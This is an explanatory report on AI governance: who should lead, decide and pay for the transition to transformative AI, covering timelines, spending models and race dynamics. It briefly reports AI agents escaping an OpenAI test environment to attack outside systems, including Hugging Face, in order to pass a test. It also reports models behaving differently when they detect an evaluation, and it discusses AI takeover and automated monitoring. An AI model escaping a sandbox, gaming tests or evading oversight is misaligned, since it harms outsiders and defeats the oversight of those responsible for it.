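# Who should manage the transition to transformative AI, and who should pay for it: companies, governments or the public

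## What is the transition to transformative AI, and what would managing it involve?

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The transition to it is the period in which such systems arrive and workplaces, governments and armies adapt to them. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, governments make and enforce the laws that apply to them, and the public lives with the results. People disagree about who should manage the transition and who should pay for it.

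### The terms and the disputes about them

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI in this way to explain a priority of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Because the definition leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed one, which any of three developments would satisfy:

- AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then sets off a revolution of that size;
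- AI that can do the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of a human worker;
- an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the revolution directly.

AI could be transformative without resembling a human mind or being strong in more than a few fields. It therefore does not have to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can.

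Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it and imagined something smaller, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a much more modest change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than anything the Black Death or the two world wars produced.

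Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions, found them all somewhat ambiguous and instead proposed three levels of practically irreversible change. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI would change most of life, as electricity did, and only "radically transformative" AI would match the industrial revolution. Existing institutions coped with electricity, though they had decades to do it. The question of who should manage the transition becomes hard at the top level, which corresponds to Karnofsky's sense of the term.

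Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Karnofsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which uses the phrases "greatly exceeds" and "virtually all domains" without giving a test for either. So two people can agree about what a system did and still disagree about how close superintelligence is.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Whether it has started depends on how much human help the definition allows. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. By that definition, the company wrote, "We are not there yet." An October 2026 article in the National Law Review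 uses the term more loosely, for a process that has already begun to emerge across the industry, and cites Anthropic's own figures as evidence. The definition could soon matter in law, because a new version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, includes a category of catastrophic risk from RSI, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines the term by computing power, which is easier to measure than capability. Under the bill, a frontier developer is anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

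A fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched two years later with about a ninth as many, well below the legal threshold. California's legislators recognized this problem and told a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027. They also noted that smaller companies behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks.

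A small group of companies leads the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces a March 2026 ranking based on people's votes between models' answers. In that ranking, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek were not far behind.

### The state of AI in late 2026

A common measure of AI progress is the length of task that a system can complete on its own about half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic reports that its best model could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that, and that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to about four. Stanford HAI also found that AI systems now reach the top scores within months on tests designed to be hard for years.

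The share of their own research that the companies have handed to AI is harder to establish, because the companies supply the figures. Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but warned that lines of code measure quantity better than quality. In September it published an index of research work, built from internal records such as Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a piece of work when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction under human supervision. By this definition, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any area the company measured.

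AI models still seem weakest at choosing what to work on. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at points where its researchers had taken a wrong direction. Another copy of Claude judged the best model's suggestion better than the human choice 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

Expected timelines shortened further in the autumn. Hashim and colleagues wrote in November that new evidence from Anthropic, and less alarming evidence from OpenAI, had led some people to expect full recursive self-improvement by the summer of 2027. Some experts think superintelligence could arrive that year, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Zvi credited Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in the weekly newsletter *AI #196*.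 It is still unclear how soon the rest of society would change. Anthropic points out that a process moves only as fast as its slowest part, and that more intelligence cannot make an election happen early or show what a drug does over decades.

### The tasks

Several published lists set out what managing the transition would take. MacAskill and Moorhouse name six preparations, including spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) lists five, starting with shared safety standards among the leading companies. Clark's *Import AI 473* (2026) summarises a four-part strategy for the United States from the research institute RAND. The lists overlap considerably and together cover eight tasks.

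Someone has to decide whether to build the next generation of AI systems and how fast. Pacing means deliberately slowing or timing development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. According to Anthropic's analysis, a credible pause needs a trigger, a condition for lifting it and someone to adjudicate.

Making the systems safe is mostly technical work. Developers have to get AI to pursue the goals people intend (alignment), keep control where alignment fails, and protect the trained models from theft. Recursive self-improvement would make this harder, since the rare faults of present models could compound as each generation builds the next. Testing also has to be independent, because a developer has an interest in the result. Test scores can mislead because advanced models can sometimes detect an evaluation and behave differently during it. The National Law Review article therefore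 recommends examining how a model reaches its answers and letting outsiders check that a company follows its own safety practices.

Misuse is hard to contain because the AI skills that help defenders also help attackers. In the first weeks of an Anthropic security project, the company's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, faster than anyone could patch them. An attacker with a comparable model could look for the same vulnerabilities.

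Power may also end up with too few people, or with AI systems instead of people. MacAskill and Moorhouse list both takeover by whoever controls superintelligence and takeover by the AI itself. People could also give up power without a takeover, by giving AI systems authority over major social decisions that people now make. Critics of this route call it handover. In *AI #197*, Zvi expects very strong pressure in that direction even if the systems are aligned.

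Two further tasks are to support people who lose work and to distribute the gains from AI. A country could do the first but fail at the second, paying decent unemployment benefits while a few shareholders keep most of the new wealth. OpenAI accepts that the economic transition may be very difficult in some ways and that "the fundamental socioeconomic contract" may have to change. Its own proposal relies on wide access to AI, as a utility like electricity or clean water.

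Finally, managing the transition would involve preparing for emergencies. RAND's strategy calls for "break-glass" plans for decision-makers to use in a crisis. California already requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Hashim and colleagues, the state announced proposals in November 2026 for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at the companies.

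### Who holds the means

No single party has the means for all eight tasks.

| Task | Companies | Governments | Publics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether and how fast to build | Control of training runs and release dates | Power to license, forbid or fund | Votes; refusal to work on AI or buy it |
| Making systems safe | Models, specialist staff, computing power | Research money, binding standards | Employees who object or report hazards |
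| Testing independently | Access to unreleased models | Power to compel access; secret intelligence on threats | University and non-profit testers, the press |
| Containing misuse | Monitoring of use, refusal of requests, closing of accounts | Police, intelligence services, export controls | Care with their own systems; reports of abuse |
| Preventing concentration of power | Ownership structure, choice of who gets access | Competition law, courts, constitutional limits | Elections, protest, withdrawal of consent |
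| Cushioning lost work | Pace of lay-offs, retraining | Taxes, benefits, labour law | Unions and bargaining |
| Distributing gains | Prices, wages, shares | Taxes and transfers, public ownership | Votes, custom |
| Responding to emergencies | Ability to switch systems off; records of what happened | Emergency powers, armed forces, diplomacy | Cooperation with emergency measures |

The companies' advantage is direct access to their own systems. Mint reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action, and roughly 50 cases a week went to a human. Nobody outside the company could have run that system. The company alone also decided how much computing power safety received, which was about 6% of the total used for AI research and development in a sample week of July.

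Governments can override companies. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The article also mentions reports that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, which suggests that the state relies on company staff for this skill. Governments can also require companies to disclose information. California, for example, requires large frontier developers to send its emergency office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

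The public's means of influence are less precise and work slowly. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly. He ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing to the Democrats in the 2026 midterm elections. But a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House, so a policy can have large majority support for years without becoming law. People can also act without going through Congress. Zvi, in *AI #195*, noted a protest at Anthropic and lawsuits that aim to make AI companies stop.

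### Externalities, public goods and collective action

Three ideas from economics recur in arguments about who should do this work and who should fund it.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no say in the action that caused it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, to pass a test. According to the National Law Review article, OpenAI did not notice until one of the targets had begun to track the attack. Hugging Face had no say in the test but had to deal with the intrusion. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock grant that companies have strong reasons of their own to avoid a catastrophe, such as protecting their reputations. But they argue that the most consequential risks, such as those to national security or democratic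 stability, are externalities of the kind that markets handle poorly.

A public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that is hard to withhold from those who have not paid. Knowledge of how fast AI is advancing inside the companies is a public good. Rivals, foreign governments and journalists can read Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* for free, while Anthropic does the work and bears any embarrassment. Private parties tend to supply too little of such goods, so economists usually look to taxes or legal duties to make up the shortfall.

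Pausing AI development is a collective action problem, in which parties acting in their own interest produce a result they all consider worse than one they could have reached by cooperating. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If only one company paused, this would mostly change who is in front, and a company that secretly continued while the others stopped could take the lead. Each company therefore has a reason to continue, even if all would prefer to stop together.

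### Leading, deciding and paying

Leading the transition means taking the initiative and organising the work, deciding means having the last word, and paying means bearing the cost, whether by plan or by default. Different parties can hold these roles. In September 2026, company heads took the initiative, while politicians held the decision on binding law. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes how Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI urged a slower pace of development, while President Trump called fears about the technology's risks "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules.

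Winter and Bullock would divide the roles differently. They want governments to build expertise and legal powers now, with negligible burdens on companies, and they say taxpayers would fund this. In the Hugging Face attack, the developer made the decisions and an outsider bore part of the cost, though nobody had planned it that way. Calling a party "responsible" for the transition can mean that it should lead, decide or pay, or that it is to blame for something already done. Showing that one of these is true does not automatically show that the others are.

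## Should managing the transition be a top global priority?

The case for giving the transition priority rests on four premises: transformative AI may arrive within years or a few decades; its effects would be very large, and some would be hard to undo; work done beforehand can change the outcome; and people are doing too little of that work now.

"Top priority" could mean that the world should give the transition more money and attention than it does today. That only requires the next dollar to do more good there than in its present use. It could also mean that the transition should be among governments' first few concerns, or that it should come before everything else. Defending the last claim requires showing that no other cause is more pressing.

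The best-known public statement on the subject makes the middle claim. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports that the signatories wanted the danger that AI could wipe out humanity treated as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not mention lost work or concentrated power, or specify who should act and who should pay.

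### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in detail for the first two premises. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their argument on growth rates. The amount of research that people do grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many equally able copies each year. This makes little difference until AI systems together do about as much research as all human scientists, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within two decades.

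They then estimate how much research a century of progress would take. Extra effort brings diminishing returns, because the easiest discoveries come first and because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, they calculate that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold in ten years. They later raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because experiments are slow and laboratory equipment is scarce. In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade. Half that rate, about 2.5-fold a year, would still meet the higher requirement.

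The calculation treats AI labour as a substitute for human labour. If AI could do nine-tenths of a research project but not the rest, the project could still go only as fast as people did their part. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly while drug trials stay slow. This only partly answers the problem, because a century's worth of progress in mathematics would not produce new weapons until someone built them. For physical production, they rely on robots that make more robots, a possibility they discuss only briefly.

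To show why speed matters, they imagine the events of the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People's thinking and election calendars would not speed up, so it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how it is handled would significantly affect the value of present and future life. Besides takeover by AI or by the people who control it, they discuss weapons such as insect-sized drones. One drone for every person on Earth could fit inside a large aircraft hangar. A dictator with a loyal automated army would no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse orders. The first country or company to claim resources in space might keep them indefinitely.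 If some AI systems turn out to have morally important experiences, people could mistreat vast numbers of them before agreeing on what they are owed.

These outcomes differ in how permanent they are. Legislators can correct a bad unemployment policy after a few years, but nobody can reverse extinction, and removing a government with an automated army might be almost as hard. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports some parts of managing the transition much more than others.

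### Work that cannot wait

If AI will soon do a century of research, perhaps it could also solve the problems it creates. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, later AI may make today's manual searches for new drugs redundant. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late.

Other problems may arrive before AI can help. A group could use moderately advanced AI to seize a government, and would then control the more advanced systems that might have restored the balance of power. Some opportunities disappear once people know who has won. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. They could agree to guarantee each other that share while both are unsure of winning, but the eventual winner would have little reason to offer it.

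Institutions also take time to build. Countries take years to negotiate treaties, and politicians who take office today may still be there when the critical decisions come. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that British and American officials in sensitive posts cannot easily use the best AI models. Changing the procurement rules now could give them better advice later.

This is a good case for starting early, but there is little direct evidence that any particular preparation would work. It also doesn't settle what to do about the speed of AI development, and two people who both put the transition first could want opposite policies. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour slowing the intelligence explosion, but one method they suggest is to start it sooner, so that the change takes longer and its fastest phase is less extreme.

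The evidence for the premise that too little is being done has changed since they wrote. In March 2025 they found it remarkable how few decision-makers were alert to a possible intelligence explosion. By late 2026 company heads were publicly asking for a slower pace, and AI had become an issue in American elections. The amount of practical work being done is harder to measure. For example, Anthropic's figure for the computing power it gives to safety covers only one week at one company.

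### How much would it be worth spending?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to quantify the priority. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, this could justify spending 5 to 10% of income each year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

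Jones then builds a model to make that allowance. In its baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and the danger comes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model gives no weight to future generations. With these inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows his results when one input changes at a time.

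| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
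| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best amount to spend, because less money is needed. Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of runs. But it was zero in a third of runs, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

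The March 2025 version appears to contain an error that makes these shares too high. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP, far more than that benefit, and would remove only two-thirds of the removable risk. The model seems to include the protection from all ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

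If the cost is counted for all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline case falls to zero, because the first dollar would buy about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending would become worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the best amount would be about 8% of GDP a year. Counting the benefit to one future generation would justify spending nearly 3% of GDP even at the baseline risk.

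The probability of extinction therefore matters more than the original results suggest. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those numbers can still justify very large spending for selfish reasons alone. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would have to give future people some weight or expect the spending to reduce risk more effectively. The effectiveness of spending is also largely a guess, since nobody has measured how much risk a year's GDP would remove. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

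### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that the transition will be sudden. They still consider AI important despite calling it "normal", and they too compare it with the industrial revolution. They disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse about how fast the change will come.

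Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes four stages: developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people begin to use the products, and organisations then rebuild their work around them. He expects the last stage to take decades. Factory owners first tried to use electricity as a direct replacement for steam, which did not work. It took them about 40 years to realise they should rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line.

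Narayanan's evidence from AI is similar. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability, which includes getting the same result each time and recognising a failed attempt, improved by only five or ten percentage points. AI speeds up coding, but Narayanan estimates that coding was only about a third of a software engineer's job. There are also more radiologists now than a decade ago, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would nearly disappear within five years.

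Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to prepare. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls for heavy investment in resilience, meaning defences spread across society. It warns that without this investment, policymakers may have to resort to harsher and less effective measures, such as trying to stop the technology from spreading. Narayanan and Kapoor support doing more than now, but they disagree with treating AI as an emergency that calls for exceptional powers.

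*AI as Normal Technology* persuaded many readers about jobs but not about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson called it one of the wisest pieces he had read on AI, but asked what would follow if it were wrong. According to *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, AI's effects may be gradual at first, but that would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Slow adoption also offers less protection against misuse. A hospital may need decades to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can use it to break into the hospital's network straight away.

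Narayanan makes an exception for a sudden break with past trends, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He doubts that self-improvement would lead quickly to superintelligence. He argues that AI does best at tasks with checkable answers and lags behind people in creativity. New medical treatments would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. But he accepts that the speed and efficiency of AI systems are checkable, and that self-improvement might soon increase both greatly. A sudden break could therefore begin in AI research long before it reached hospitals or law firms.

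### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the idea of an intelligence explosion more directly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), arguing that its defenders have not justified the growth rates they assume. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. One slow step can delay a whole process, and computer chips face physical limits. Huge increases in computing power have often produced much smaller gains in performance.

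MacAskill and Moorhouse account for easy ideas running out. They see only about an even chance that AI research on software alone would keep accelerating AI progress, but their case for a century of progress in a decade does not depend on it. Even in their conservative scenario, though, algorithms and computing power still improve quickly for ten years after AI matches human research. Thorstad's doubts apply to that assumption too.

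His other objection is to some philosophers' argument that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important because so many people could live in the future. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad shows that a high level of risk can weaken this argument. Suppose every century carries the same risk of extinction, and each century that humanity survives has a value of *v*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk then has an expected gain of *f* × *v*, however high the risk is. Even removing all of it would gain only the value of one century, because every later century would still carry the original risk.

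The usual reply is that the present is an unusually dangerous period, a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall, so surviving it would secure a very long future. Thorstad points out that this requires the risk to become extremely low and stay there, and he finds little reason to expect that. His objection is a serious problem for anyone who puts AI above every other cause because of trillions of future people, but it matters much less for a case based on people alive now, such as Jones's.

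### Early and late forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates for AGI than the AI companies do. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

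The survey counted AI as AGI only if it outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could cause a lot of trouble before it met that standard, for example by automating AI research or helping someone design a pathogen. Those who expect full recursive self-improvement by the summer of 2027 are predicting a different event, so their forecast and the survey's could both be right.

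Past forecasts also give some reason to expect earlier dates. In another 2026 report, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. The length of tasks AI can complete has also grown faster than the trend MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated in 2025. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn against reading too much into single events. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that people had moved towards their view because one model, GPT-5, was disappointing, and the same caution applies to one impressive model.

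Together, the experts' two medians still imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If the forecasters are right, governments have time to test institutions and train specialists, and less reason to adopt emergency measures that would be hard to undo.

### Poverty, pandemics and climate change

Money and political attention spent on AI cannot go to other problems. Jones's figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. In his baseline case, the first dollars spent on reducing AI risk would save one American life in expectation for about $16 million. If American spending protected everyone on Earth, the cost would fall to roughly $670,000 per life. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best malaria programmes save a life for several thousand dollars.

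On these numbers, people who care equally about everyone alive today should fund malaria prevention first. The comparison changes if the risk is much higher, if future people count, or if small amounts of early work are unusually effective. Jones's effectiveness figure is for spending a whole year's GDP, and a few million dollars for security research or treaty design might reduce the risk far more per dollar. This supports spending more on AI risk than now, until the best opportunities run out, but it does not justify taking several percent of GDP from everything else.

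Some work on managing the transition would also serve other causes. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling protective equipment and installing germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors to guard against engineered pathogens, and both measures would also help in a natural pandemic. The work overlaps less with reducing poverty. AI could make the world much richer, but poor people would benefit only if they received a share.

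Climate change is already doing measurable damage, while estimates of extinction risk from AI are mostly expert opinion. That is a reason to keep funding climate policy, but not a reason to treat the risk from AI as zero. Jones notes that his method would also work for climate change or asteroids. The world can pay to reduce several risks at once, and the case for each depends on the size of the risk and the cost of reducing it.

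### The companies' interest in the priority

Some critics think AI companies promote fears of catastrophe out of self-interest. The commentary site Flux asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to focus on existential risk. One answer it gives is that warning about a hypothetical danger takes far less sacrifice than dealing with AI's immediate harms and costs.

A company's motive does not make its warning false, and researchers with no stake in the companies share some of the same fears. The criticism is more useful for checking whether a company would benefit from a particular proposal. A company would gain from treating the transition as a priority if it asked for public money for its own safety research, but would give something up if it accepted binding limits on its own training. Jones suggests another option, taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

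Companies and the public may also differ in how much risk they will accept. In lecture slides on whether to develop AI at all, Jones (2025) considers a technology that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People who still value extra wealth highly as they get richer would accept a 33% chance of extinction, and Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are like this. More cautious people, for whom extra wealth soon matters less, would accept 2% or less. The risk people accept also depends on what they expect to gain. If AI also halved death rates, even quite cautious people would accept about 25%, because they already risk dying of cancer.

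### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Another common objection is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks.

Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate risks and a third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

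The headlines about existential risk strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

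One result suggested that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of significance after correction, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

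The experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines. They could not detect whether years of talk about extinction had changed research budgets or what legislators work on. Critics who worry about money and political time could still be right, but they would need evidence about budgets and legislation.

Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to win public support for making the transition a priority. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. They found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern.

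## What coordination does the transition require?

Competition between AI companies makes it hard for one to pause alone and gives each a reason to cut its safety work. How much coordination the transition needs depends on how strong this pressure is and whether companies and countries can check what the others are doing.

### A race between two firms

An example with invented numbers shows how the pressure works. Two firms are racing to build a valuable AI system, and each chooses once between being careful and being fast. The winner gets a prize worth 100. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. The risk of disaster is 2% if both are careful, 10% if only one is fast and 20% if both are fast. In a disaster, nobody gets the prize and both firms lose the same amount.

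Suppose that amount is 100. A fast firm with a careful rival has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and, if it does, an 80% chance of winning. Together, these chances are worth 72. Subtracting 10 for the 10% risk of losing 100 leaves 62. The table shows a firm's expected payoff for this loss and two larger ones.

| Loss in a disaster | Both careful | Fast, with a careful rival | Careful, with a fast rival | Both fast |
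|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 62 | 8 | 20 |
| 250 | 44 | 47 | −7 | −10 |
| 300 | 43 | 42 | −12 | −20 |

When the loss is 100, each firm does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 62 instead of 47 if the rival is careful, and 20 instead of 8 if the rival is fast. Both firms therefore go fast and get 20 each, though they would get 47 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be careful doesn't solve it, because each firm would gain by breaking its promise.

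When the loss is 300, each firm does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so the firms need no agreement. When the loss is between about 220 and 288, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival. Each would prefer the other to be careful, but if both wait for that, both get the worst result.

The firms count only their own losses. If a disaster also cost everyone else 10,000, two fast firms would raise the public's expected loss from 200 to 2,000 without changing either firm's calculation. Legal liability could transfer some of that loss to the firms. Reducing the advantage of speed would also help. If a fast firm beat a careful one only 60% of the time, a firm would do better to be careful even if a disaster cost it only 100.

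A large enough disaster stops the race in this two-firm example, but it may not in others. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe is, because the winner gains so much and everyone shares the disaster. The two-firm example assumes that one firm's care always lowers the risk. If a rival would cause the disaster anyway, holding back would protect nobody, and the size of the disaster would not affect the choice.

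### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model

The best-known model of this problem, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has any number, *n*, of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

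A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose complete safety if that number is above 1. At that level of safety, no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

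Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which everyone knows everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
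| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually make the AI race more dangerous, and less enmity between teams makes it safer. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because then only weak teams cut back on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

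Surprisingly, knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is only slightly ahead will cut safety to keep its lead, while a team that knows nothing about its rivals' progress has less reason to gamble. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this finding with a later model, in which the leader can also learn that its rivals are far behind and slow down. The four leading American companies were almost level in the March 2026 ranking, so learning about rivals seems more likely to make them cut safety than slow down.

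This weakens the case for AI companies publishing more about their progress. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and real companies need information about one another to enforce an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can hinder trust. The most important information for an agreement is evidence of each company's safety practices, which outsiders could check without telling rivals exactly how capable its next model is.

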